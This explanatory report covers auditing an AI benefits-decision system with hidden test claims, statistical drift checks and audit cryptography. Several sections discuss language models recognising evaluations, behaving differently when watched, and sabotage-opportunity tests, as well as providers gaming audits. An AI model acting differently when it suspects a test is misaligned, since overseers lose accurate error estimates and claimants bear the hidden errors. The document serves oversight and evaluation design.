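Realism can make the right answer less certain, too. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) quotes the Houston laboratory's director, Peter Stout, who warns that real evidence is likely to be "decayed, smelly, sticky, foul and unusual". Neuman and colleagues deliberately included poor evidence in their firearms tests, and marked many bullets with invisible ink to track which gun had fired them. Across 51 cases, examiners never reported a false match or a false exclusion.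 But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer, and the laboratory accepts that answer when the marks are too poor to support another. A blurred payslip raises the same problem for the benefits office, because the best response may be to ask for a clearer copy. The office should decide which responses it will accept before it sends the probe, or it will be tempted to excuse any response it gets.

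### Projected threats at airports

Airports test screeners with images that combine real and invented material. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's belongings. The airport records how many of these threats each screener catches and sends those with low scores for more training.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. At least 12 screeners rated each image. By their average ratings, 34% of the images showed an artefact, such as a bomb that appears to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. These faults appeared in 8% of the images of bags and 65%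 of the images of loose items in trays. A tray with a jacket and a phone has fewer plausible places for a gun than a cluttered bag.

This somewhat supports making probes by altering real claims, as long as the claims have enough detail for the alterations to fit in. A changed date is less conspicuous in a long employment history than in a claim with three lines of text.

The 34% comes from raters who knew that every image contained a projected threat and could press a button to outline it, so it does not measure how often screeners recognise threats as fake at work. Asked whether the threat looked artificial in general, the raters agreed for only 14% of images. The study also included no real threats for comparison. Still, screeners at the airport caught 88% of projected threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. A gun projected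 on top of a purse is easy to see, even if the screener does not realise that it is a test.

### How well language models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model read a transcript and answered up to five questions. Some asked directly whether the transcript was an evaluation, and others asked, for example, whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone. The model's score for the transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to an evaluation. Questions that work well for one model can be nearly useless for another, so the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set for each model.

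The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, so later models can probably do better still. A question that mentions evaluations might make a model rate every transcript as more likely to be an evaluation. The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so this would matter only if the question raised them more for some transcripts than for others, which Li and colleagues couldn't rule out.

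They also found that the models were partly reacting to who had written the transcript. In a separate comparison, all six models rated real conversations with Claude as more like real use than real conversations with GPT or Gemini. Which model was in the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Replacing the last few messages with new ones, a method OpenAI proposed, did not remove the effect. If one language model writes all the benefits office's probes, a classifier may learn to recognise that model's style. The decision system could react to the same style, so the office should vary who writes the probes and include real claims that applicants wrote with AI help.

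Many of Li and colleagues' evaluations were short question-and-answer benchmarks, which make little attempt to look like real work. The UK AI Security Institute tried harder to disguise its tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in which another model played the user and produced the results of the assistant's actions. The researchers summarised tasks from records of their own staff using the real assistant, then ran those tasks through the imitation. They showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from an evaluation. Of the three models tested, two did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62% of the time.

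The researchers also used the imitation for the tests they wanted to run, in which a model working in an AI company had an opportunity to sabotage safety research. All the models judged the simulated transcripts more test-like than the real ones. Their explanations often mentioned the sensitive situation and the high stakes.

Souly and colleagues use this contrast to separate cues in the task from cues in its surroundings. Holding the task fixed isolates cues in the surroundings, such as the way the user writes or the files the assistant finds. Their imitation had largely removed those cues, but the task itself remained a cue because opportunities for sabotage aren't a normal part of a coding assistant's work. In the benefits office, a missing wage record is a cue in the surroundings, and an income exactly one dollar over the limit is a cue in the task.

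A task cue does little harm if it appears as often in real cases as in test cases. Real claimants sometimes earn one dollar too much, and if that detail leads the system to treat a case as a possible test, it will treat theirs the same way. The test case then still shows how the system handles such people. The overseer can't assume this when the tested situation almost never occurs in real work.

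The 62% figure warrants some caution because all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts it had produced itself. Given what Li and colleagues found about writing style, this difference could have raised or lowered the results for the other two models.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it is deciding a claim. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how well models would recognise tests unprompted, although the bound would not hold for a model that hid its ability when asked. They didn't measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

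In the sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and the pre-release Opus 4.5 in 17.1%, yet Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling tests from real use when asked. An overseer who judged by the unprompted remarks would have concluded that Opus was less able to recognise the tests. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the models, but they note that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

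A model may also carry information about testing that never appears in its output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such information in the internal activations of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used a linear probe, a kind of detector unrelated to the probes that an overseer sends. To build it, they gave each model 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair began "You are talking to a real user" and the other began "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The average difference between the two prompts' activations gave a direction, and the detector scored a new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

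At the best layer of each model, the detector separated ordinary chat prompts from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. The two sets also differ in subject and style, which may account for some of this. When the models answered 1,000 of the honesty questions three times each, at least 93.9% of every model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, according to a language model grader. The detector's scores were almost unrelated to whether an answer showed awareness. But when the researchers pushed the activations towards the evaluation side, the models they tried this on mentioned being tested more often. This suggests that the signal can affect what a model writes, even though it usually doesn't show.

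So the benefits office would prove very little by searching the system's drafts for remarks about tests. None of these studies tested a system that decides claims, so we don't know how often such a system acts on recognizing a test. The office can still work out how much that behavior would matter.

### How recognition distorts an error rate

Suppose a system deviates only on cases that it does not take for tests. Let *d* be its deviation rate on those cases, *t* the share of probes it recognises and *f* the share of real cases it mistakes for probes. Then

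deviation rate on probes = *d*(1 − *t*)

deviation rate on real cases = *d*(1 − *f*)

If the system recognises 90% of probes and mistakes 5% of real cases for probes, its deviation rate falls to 10% of *d* on probes but only to 95% of *d* on real cases.

Suppose the benefits office's system decides wrongly on 10% of the claims it takes to be real. It will get 9.5% of real claims wrong, or 1,900 a month. Out of 300 probes, it will get about three wrong, so the office would estimate an error rate of 1%, or about 200 wrong decisions a month. Sending 3,000 probes would make the office more certain of this wrong estimate by narrowing the 95% range to about 0.7% to 1.4%.

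Neither formula includes the number of probes, so making probes rarer doesn't directly reduce the distortion, though it could help indirectly. Among 20,000 real claims and 300 probes, the system would flag 1,000 real claims and 270 probes as tests, so almost four in five of its flags would be wrong. A system that took this into account might require stronger evidence before treating a case as a test, which would lower both *t* and *f*. But a system might equally behave well whenever a test was possible, so the overseer can't count on it to require stronger evidence.

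The office could correct its estimate by multiplying it by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *t*), which is 9.5 here, if it knew *t*. It doesn't, and a small error in *t* changes the multiplier a lot. If the system recognised 95% of probes instead of 90%, the right multiplier would be 19.

We can put the AUROC figures above in the same terms if we assume that suspicion scores for probes and for real cases follow bell curves of equal width, and that the system sets its threshold so that it mistakes 5% of real cases for probes. The last column shows what the office would see when the true error rate on real claims is 9.5%.

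| AUROC | Where the figure comes from | Probes recognised | Error rate on probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Guessing | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.62 | Best model on ordinary coding tasks, Souly and colleagues | 11% | 8.9% |
| 0.76 | Weakest models, Li and colleagues | 26% | 7.4% |
| 0.89 | Strongest model, Li and colleagues | 54% | 4.6% |
| 0.98 | The worked example | 90% | 1.0% |

The 0.62 is the accuracy of choosing between two transcripts, which is equivalent to an AUROC under these assumptions. With well-disguised probes, the office would lose little accuracy, even if the system acted on every suspicion. If the probes were as recognisable as ordinary benchmarks, the office would miss about half of the errors made by a system that spots probes as well as Li and colleagues' strongest model.

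Recognition of probes also distorts comparisons between versions. If an old version recognises 54% of probes and its replacement recognises 90%, the error rate on probes falls from 4.6% to 1.0%, though real claimants fare no better. Recognition also shrinks the gaps measured with matched pairs. If a system recognises 90% of probes and treats two names differently only when it classifies a claim as real, the probes will show a tenth of the gap that exists among real claims.

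Having people re-examine real decisions avoids this problem because it directly measures the quantity in the second formula. If reviewers found about 28 errors in a random sample of 300 real decisions, and comparable probes had produced three, the office would know that the probe figure was misleading. The system might have recognized the probes, or the probes might simply have been easier cases, but either way the office should stop relying on that figure.

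### What hidden probes cost

Most of Houston's materials were cheap, but the blood tubes cost about $29,000 in 2018. Labour was the larger commitment. Five members of the quality division worked on the programme alongside other duties, and Hundl and colleagues conclude that a laboratory needs at least two full-time people for it. Houston aims for blind tests to equal 5% of completed casework.

At the benefits office, 5% would be 1,000 probes a month. If an official spent 10 to 30 minutes reviewing each draft, as in Nevada, those probes would take 167 to 500 hours of officials' time. Even 300 probes would take 50 to 150 hours. The office could save that time by removing each probe once the system has drafted a decision, but it would then learn nothing about whether officials catch bad drafts. Learning that may be worth the officials' time.

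Officials should know that the office sends test claims, but not which claims are tests. The US body that coordinates forensic standards recommends this arrangement for laboratories, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*. But planted cases can change how people decide the real ones. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search simulated scans, 4% of which contained a tumour. In one condition, they added enough scans with tumours to raise the share to 44%. Compared with a procedure in which two people read every scan, volunteers in this condition found more tumours but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell scans with tumours from scans without them hardly differed. The volunteers weren't radiologists, and 44% is far more than any office would plant. Even so, officials who often see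 deliberately faulty drafts may start to overturn sound ones.

Invented claims must also not have real effects. Mejia and colleagues list, among the main obstacles to blind testing, the risk of releasing a test result as if it belonged to a real case. Houston gave its invented suspects real street addresses. If the benefits office did the same, its letters could reach a stranger. The office has to stop letters and payments after the decision, because the system could read a marker on the claim itself.

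The safest arrangement is probably to keep the probe numbers on a separate list that neither the decision system nor the reviewing officials can see. The office also needs this list to exclude probes from its statistics. Suppose it sends 1,000 difficult probes in a month and the system correctly approves 30% of them. With the probes included, the office would count 12,300 approvals out of 21,000 claims, or 58.6%, when the real rate is 60%. That is about four standard errors below normal and would set off the alarm, even though neither the system nor the claimants had changed. The office should also remove probes from any records it uses to train a later version, or that version could learn to recognize them.

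## Providers that answer test cases differently

Even when a model can't tell a test case from a real one, the company that runs it may be able to, because it can see who sent the case. On 31 December 2025, Reuters reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had identified the searches Japanese regulators were likely to use to find scam advertisements and had removed such ads from the results. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the story, which Horwitz based on internal Meta documents.

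In 2024 Japanese regulators were using the Ad Library, a public database of the ads on Meta's platforms, as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. Meta feared that they would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff listed the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched to find fraudulent ads there, then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to a later memo, the searches found fewer than 100 such ads in the final week and none in the last four days. Japan did not impose the verification rule.

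Meta later used the method in other countries. Carrier Management (2025), which also carries the Reuters story, quotes a document about keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also reran its fraud checks on every ad that appeared in a new library search, but not on other ads.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, since the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions probably spared some users from seeing scams. But after Meta removed scam ads from the results for particular keywords, those results no longer showed how common scams were among its other ads. In December 2026 the European Commission said it had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements" on Facebook and Instagram, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026).

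A vendor that supplies the benefits office's decision system could do something similar. If the office sends probes from a separate test account, the vendor can give that account a better version of the system. The vendor can also return the same decision for any two claims that arrive together and differ only in the name, so that every matched pair agrees. The office can make this harder by sending probes through the same account as its real claims. Outside auditors often can't do that, because many audits go through a separate interface that the company provides. Regulators also usually have to announce an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

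Some mismatches are unintentional. The same paper mentions a Meta programme that gave scientists inconsistent data. Whatever the reason, the auditor has learned that the audited answers don't represent the live service.

### How few answers a provider has to change

Suppose an auditor sends the vendor 200 claims from group A and 200 from group B. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, and the vendor passes if the gap is within some tolerance. The gap depends only on the decisions in each group, so the vendor can shrink it without knowing which claims deserve approval.

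Changing one decision in a group of 200 moves that group's approval rate by 1/200. In a smaller group it moves the rate further, so the cheapest way to close the gap is to change answers in the smaller group. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, derive from this the minimum number of answers that a provider has to change:

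*m* = (gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group, rounded up

Suppose the system approves 126 of 200 claims from group A (63%) and 104 of 200 from group B (52%), and the tolerance is 10 points. The gap is 1 point over the tolerance, and 1% of 200 claims is two claims. The vendor can pass by approving two more claims from group B, which brings the gap down to exactly 10 points. If group B made up only 40 of the 400 claims, one changed answer would be enough.

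To catch this, the auditor can plant *canaries*, which are test cases whose true answers it already knows. The true answer here is the one that the live system gives, and the auditor might learn it by first sending the case through the public service. If the vendor changes *m* of *n* answers, each canary has an *m*/*n* chance of being among them. The vendor will leave alone any canary that it recognises, so Godinot and colleagues multiply this by *q*, the chance that a canary goes unrecognised. With *k* canaries,

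chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

With two changed answers in 400, five canaries and a *q* of 0.8, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. Raising it to 95% would take about 750 canaries, more than the number of cases in the audit. An auditor who knew the live system's answers to that many cases could calculate the gap directly, without the audit.

In this example, the vendor turns refusals in group B into approvals. Placing all five canaries among group B's 96 refusals raises the chance of detection to about 8%. A vendor that guessed this placement could refuse two more claims from group A instead.

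### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

The vendor can pass with two changes because it knows exactly which 400 answers the auditor will use. Godinot and colleagues propose an *oblivious audit*, which keeps this from the provider:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases, say 2,000.
2. The provider runs its system on all of them and stores the answers in a database. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that would no longer match if the provider changed an answer later.
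3. The auditor picks 400 candidates at random, with a few canaries among them, and retrieves their answers without revealing which ones it is reading.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from those 400 answers and checks the canaries.

The third step uses private information retrieval. In simplified form, an auditor who wants the seventh answer writes a list of numbers with a 1 in seventh place and 0 everywhere else, and encrypts it. The encryption lets the provider multiply each stored answer by the matching number and add up the results without being able to read the list. The total is the seventh answer, still encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it. A further proof shows that the provider used the database from which the digest was computed. In Godinot and colleagues' timings, a retrieval from a 128-kilobyte database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a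 millisecond.

The provider now has to prepare for any 400 of the 2,000. A random sample may show a larger gap than the full candidate set does, so the provider needs to bring the full gap below the tolerance by some margin. Godinot and colleagues show that a provider will pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it changes this many answers:

*m* = (gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*ₘᵢₙ)) × *N*ₘᵢₙ

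Here *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the sample, and *N*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group among the candidates. With groups of 200 and 1,000 and a 95% chance of passing, the margin under the square root is 0.209. The provider then changes 220 answers, and five canaries catch it 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit.

This comparison favors the oblivious audit, because the provider may need to change fewer than 220 answers, whereas the two answers in the ordinary audit are a true minimum. Under the formula, the provider must also bring the gap 21 points below the tolerance. A gap can't be smaller than zero, so the formula applies only if the tolerance is at least 21 points, which is very lax. If the higher approval rate is 60%, the four-fifths rule that US employment regulators use would flag any gap above 12 points.

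By a rough calculation, the gap in a random sample of 400 has a standard error of about 4.4 points around the gap in the candidate set. With a tolerance of 10 points, a provider that wants to pass 95% of the time has to change about 80 answers to bring the candidate gap about 7 points below the tolerance. Five canaries would catch the provider about 15% of the time. If it changed only ten answers, bringing the candidate gap exactly to the tolerance, it would pass about half the time and the canaries would catch it about 2% of the time, as before. So hiding the sample helps only to the extent that the provider wants a safety margin. A provider that changed nothing would still pass about 40% of the time, because its candidate gap exceeds the tolerance by only one point, which is small next to the standard error.

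Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to models they had trained on three real datasets: one of credit-card defaults, COMPAS (records of US defendants and whether they reoffended), and HateDay (tweets labelled for hate speech). In each case the provider tried to hide half its gap, and the auditor read half of the candidates. The detection figures below are for 50 canaries.

| Data and groups compared | Gap | Answers changed, known sample | Answers changed, hidden sample | Detection, known sample | Detection, hidden sample |
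|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, marriage | 0.9 points | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit, gender | 2.8 points | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 points | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 points | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection is poor on HateDay because the gap is tiny and the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the candidates. The hidden sample seems to help a lot in the other rows, but the tolerance was smaller than the margin in every row, so the formula didn't apply and the researchers instead counted the changes that would remove the gap entirely. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from comparing a provider that removes half its gap with one that removes all of it. On COMPAS race, a provider that accepts an 80% chance of passing, as the researchers assumed, would need only about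 94 changes by the same rough calculation as above. Fifty canaries would catch it about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for a known sample.

The digest commits the provider to its answers, but it doesn't show that the live system produced them. A vendor could run a fairer model on all 2,000 candidates and keep the old one for claimants. Only the canaries connect the audited model to the deployed one, and only if their answers come from the live service. Godinot and colleagues also allow canaries labelled by crowd workers, but crowd workers can only judge what the answer should be, so a genuine error in the system would look like manipulation.

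### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor who has test cases with known correct answers can look for signs of manipulation in the error rate, because a provider usually has to turn some correct answers into wrong ones to close a gap. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who sets a limit on errors and treats any provider that exceeds it as dishonest.

The auditor has to keep these cases and answers secret. A provider that knows them can pass both tests if any set of answers is both fair enough and accurate enough. The method also fails if the right answers show no gap between the groups, because the provider can then make its decisions fairer without making them less accurate.

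The researchers tried this on celebrity photographs and US census records, using standard methods for making models fairer to simulate the provider's manipulation. Even honest models disagreed with the labels on roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so the auditor had to set a loose limit on disagreement, and providers could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. Using up to 5,000 cases eliminated the problem in only one of four tests, where the model had to judge whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit.

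In the benefits office, the law settles most simple claims, so an auditor could set a strict limit for those. A vendor would have much more room to hide changes among the complex claims, where even experts disagree. A low error rate shows only that the audited answers could have come from a good system, and the vendor may still be running a worse one for claimants.

### Comparing the audit with ordinary service

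An auditor can check for this most directly by comparing the answers it receives with those ordinary users receive. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, show why this second source is necessary. If a provider connects the audit interface to a compliant substitute, the auditor cannot distinguish the provider from one whose deployed system is compliant, however many queries it sends through that interface.

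If the auditor could match cases from the two sources exactly, a single mismatch would expose the provider. Usually the match is imperfect. The audit interface may record a person's gender, for example, while the public data show only a name. Let *p* be the accuracy of the matching. An honest provider then produces mismatches at a rate of 1 − *p*. If the provider changes a share *c* of the answers, the rate becomes

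*cp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

The auditor raises an alarm when there are more mismatches than matching errors can plausibly explain. In an experiment on US census data, the researchers inferred gender from names with 94.2% accuracy. They detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries.

At that accuracy, 127 checks would give an average of about 7.4 mismatches for an honest provider and about 19 for one that had changed a tenth of its answers. A provider that had changed only two answers in 400 would give about 7.9, too small a difference to notice. The comparison is therefore good at detecting a substitute model but would probably miss a few changed answers.

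The auditor also needs an independent estimate of the matching accuracy, such as one from a census. A provider that supplied the estimate could understate it and pass off changed answers as matching errors.

This method does tie the audited model to the deployed one, because the reference consists of decisions that real people received. The benefits office already has those decisions, so an auditor could ask it for some recent claims with their drafts and mix them in with the probes as canaries. A vendor that keeps past claims might recognise them, which would lower *q*. The auditor should also measure beforehand how often the live system gives different answers to the same claim.

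### Binding the provider after the audit

Even an honest audit of 400 cases ties the provider down on only those 400. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair a company can become afterwards while still giving the same answer to every audited case. The company can widen the gap by approving people it had refused in the favoured group and refusing people it had approved in the other group. Let *N* be the number of such people, *B* the number of audited cases and *s* the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses its cases, the company can widen the gap by at least

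(*N* − *B*) / *s*

Suppose the benefits office's 20,000 monthly claims come from two groups of 10,000, and the system approves 60% of each. Then *N* is 4,000 refusals in one group plus 6,000 approvals in the other, or 10,000. After an audit of 400 claims, the vendor could still create a 96-point gap in approval rates by approving everyone in one group and almost no one in the other.

No vendor would go that far, since anyone who looked at the approval rates would notice. The calculation also assumes a model that can memorise any set of answers. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary models on student, credit and COMPAS data, the gap widened by less than the formula allows. Auditing more cases reduced the widening but did not eliminate it. If the vendor doesn't recognise a returning auditor, an auditor who brings new cases has a good chance of noticing a large change, which is one reason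 to keep sending test cases after a system has passed.

Cryptography can link audit answers to decisions about claimants more firmly. The provider publishes a digest of its model and attaches a *zero-knowledge proof* to each answer. The proof shows that this model produced the answer, but doesn't reveal how the model works. If audit answers and decisions about claimants both carry proofs that match the same digest, the same model produced both.

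Not every cryptographic scheme does this. Godinot and colleagues survey one from 2023 that proves a provider trained a decision tree fairly, but the provider could still use a different tree in service. Another in their survey, from 2025, comes closer by checking fairness on the data a system receives while in use. Such schemes need the provider's cooperation and may require a lot of computation. Secure hardware can certify which program it runs, but the auditor then has to trust the manufacturer. For the benefits office, the proof would have to cover the whole version, not only the model. Without a proof, the office has to rely on statistical tests of whether the service runs the promised model.

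### Auditors who work for the provider

All of these methods assume an honest auditor. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, consider audits that many organisations run together, because a single hospital or employer rarely has enough varied cases. Each organisation sends its own cases to the system. To protect privacy, it tells the others only how many cases it sent from each group and how many of those got a positive decision. Nobody can check these counts, so an auditor secretly working for the provider can invent them.

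In one test, 20 honest auditors examined a language model that labelled online comments as toxic or harmless. It flagged comments about Muslims 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. When each auditor reported only once, two dishonest auditors could make the model look fair. Reporting in rounds, with a fixed number of cases in each, limits how much any one auditor can contribute. But without a further defence, one dishonest auditor still made the model look fair after about 80% of the rounds, and three did so after about 10%.

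Biswas and colleagues compare each auditor's new report with its own earlier ones. Ignoring auditors whose figures differ from the majority's could exclude honest ones, whose figures also differ because they serve different people. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same pool of cases, so its proportions stay about the same, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out what the others find. A report *S* standard deviations away from the auditor's own record gets a weight of 1/(1 + *S*)², so a report three standard deviations away gets a weight of 1/16.

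This cut the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed as fair. Models close to the limit were harder to judge because a small shift could change the verdict. The weighting rule is also vulnerable to auditors who invent the same proportions in every round, because they would look consistent. An auditor who learned the true gap from the provider could choose those proportions in advance.

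Biswas and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the audited model is the deployed one, because the auditors' cases look like ordinary traffic. But in their scheme the auditors know each other's identities, so a dishonest one could give the provider their names, and the provider could then treat those organisations' accounts differently. The benefits office runs the same risk with its list of probe numbers. If an official passes the list to the vendor, the vendor can identify the probes however realistic they are.

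## Statistics over real decisions

Even a vendor that can identify every probe can't hide how it treats real claimants, because the benefits office records those decisions in its own log. The office can compare the decisions over time and between groups, even though it usually doesn't know which were right.

### What the log can show

For each claim, the log should record the facts the system received, any score it gave, its draft, the official's final decision and the system version in use. The office can use these records to calculate approval rates, the spread of scores and the gaps between groups of claimants. It can also count how often officials overrule a draft and how often appeals reverse a refusal. Each of these figures can change even if the system stays the same.

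| Figure | A system change that would move it | Something else that would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A new version refuses more complex claims | More complex claims arrive |
| Spread of scores | A new version scores most claims near the cut-off | More borderline claimants apply |
| Gap between groups | A new version treats some names differently | One group's claims become more complex |
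| Overrides by officials | Drafts get worse | Officials read drafts more carefully |
| Reversals on appeal | More refusals are wrong | A charity starts helping claimants to appeal |

The office can partly separate the effect of draft quality on override rates from the effect of who reviews the drafts by assigning claims to officials at random. Each official then receives drafts of the same average quality. If one official overrules 12% of 500 drafts and another overrules 2% of 500, the difference almost certainly comes from the officials.

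### Comparing two months

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of cases differ by more than chance would explain. For a rate, such as approvals in June and July, the usual choice is a z test:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of claims, and *p* is the approval rate over both months combined. If nothing has changed, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. A fall from 60% to 56% at the benefits office, with 20,000 claims a month, gives a *z* of about 8. The same fall in the small district, with 200 claims a month, gives about 0.8. The standard error is larger than for a single month because the June figure is also subject to chance.

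Dolin and colleagues list Welch's t-test as the choice for comparing an average, such as the average weekly payment awarded, when the two months may also differ in spread. A chi-squared test can compare the shares of several categories, such as the reasons given for refusal.

An unchanged approval rate can hide a change in the scores behind it. Suppose the system scores each claim from 0 to 100 and approves those that score at least 50. In both months, 40% of claims score below 50, but the share scoring below 20 rises from 10% to 16%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would notice. For every possible score, it compares the share of claims at or below that score in the two months, and it takes the largest difference, *D*. In this example *D* is at least 0.06. At the 5% level, the test signals a change when

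*D* > 1.36 × √((*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁*n*₂))

That limit is 0.0136 for two months of 20,000 claims each and 0.136 for two months of 200 each. The test suits a single numerical variable and needs no assumption about the shape of its distribution. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test instead when rare, extreme values matter most.

Neither test looks at combinations of facts. Suppose that in June half the claimants are self-employed and half have disputed dates, with no connection between the two. In July the shares are still half and half, but now all the self-employed have disputed dates and nobody else does. A test on either fact alone finds nothing. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases, using a measure of how similar any two cases are:

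MMD² = average similarity within June + average similarity within July − 2 × average similarity between June and July

The similarity is 1 when two claims match on both facts and 0 otherwise. Two June claims match a quarter of the time, two July claims match half the time, and a June claim matches a July claim a quarter of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25. It would be 0 if the two months had the same mix of claims. To see how large MMD² could get by chance, the office can shuffle the claims between the two months many times and recalculate it each time.

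MMD can test dozens of fields at once, but the result depends heavily on the similarity measure. Dolin and colleagues also warn that tests on many fields need more cases and can have low power. If one field out of a hundred has changed, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on that field may detect a change that MMD misses. It makes sense to run single-field tests on the few fields that matter most for decisions and MMD on the rest.

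All these tests detect a difference without explaining it. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website where visits from younger users suddenly drop. The site may be running a campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor may be holding a sale, or a fault may be corrupting the records. The test result is the same in all three cases, but the right response might be to wait, retrain the model or repair the data.

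### Standardising to a fixed mix of claims

The benefits office's most pressing question is whether a change in approvals came from the claims or from the system. It can answer part of this by calculating what the approval rate would have been if the mix of claims had stayed the same. If *r*ₖ is this month's approval rate for claims of kind *k*, and *w*ₖ is that kind's share of the claims in the baseline month, then

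standardised rate = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

The table applies the office's baseline mix, 70% simple and 30% complex, to the baseline and to two other months.

| | Complex claims | Simple claims approved | Complex claims approved | Raw rate | Standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 72% | 32% | 60% | 60% |
| More complex claims | 40% | 72% | 32% | 56% | 60% |
| Fewer complex claims, harsher version | 20% | 72% | 12% | 60% | 54% |

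Standardising removes the four-point fall that comes only from the extra complex claims. In the last row, 800 people with complex claims who would have been approved before have been refused. An alarm on the raw rate would not go off, because extra simple claims exactly offset the lost approvals. The standardised rate falls to 54%. Its standard error is about 0.3 points for the whole office, so the fall is clear. In the small district, the same fall would be only about two standard errors.

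The office can do the same calculation by weighting each claim by its kind's share in the baseline divided by that kind's share now. In the last row, each simple claim counts as 70/80, or 0.875, and each complex claim as 30/20, or 1.5. Weights are more convenient when the office wants to adjust for many facts at once, because a statistical model can estimate the weights. But if a kind of claim has almost disappeared, the few that remain get very large weights, and the result depends mostly on chance. If it has disappeared entirely, the office can't use weights to find out how the system would decide such claims.

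Standardising removes only the differences that the office has recorded. If complex claims become harder, say because more of them involve disputed dates, the standardised rate will fall even though the system is unchanged. The office also has to classify claims independently of the decision system. If the system does the sorting, a new version could relabel claims and alter both the mix and the approval rates. When the standardised rate moves, the office can resend its old probes to check whether the system has changed.

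### Faulty records that look like different claimants

If the link to the state's wage records fails and the system reads a missing wage as zero, the log will show a sudden increase in claimants with no income. This is a system change, because the same people are applying and the system now decides their claims differently, but it looks like an intake change. Standardising by recorded income would wrongly attribute some or all of the resulting rise in approvals to claimants being poorer.

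Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how much this confusion matters, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Because it takes time to learn who actually leaves, they estimated the model's current accuracy by reweighting past customers, whose outcomes were known, to match the present mix. This is similar to standardising, except that the weights make old cases represent current ones. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses departing customers or wrongly flags loyal ones.

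| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| A fault set activity to zero in half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 |
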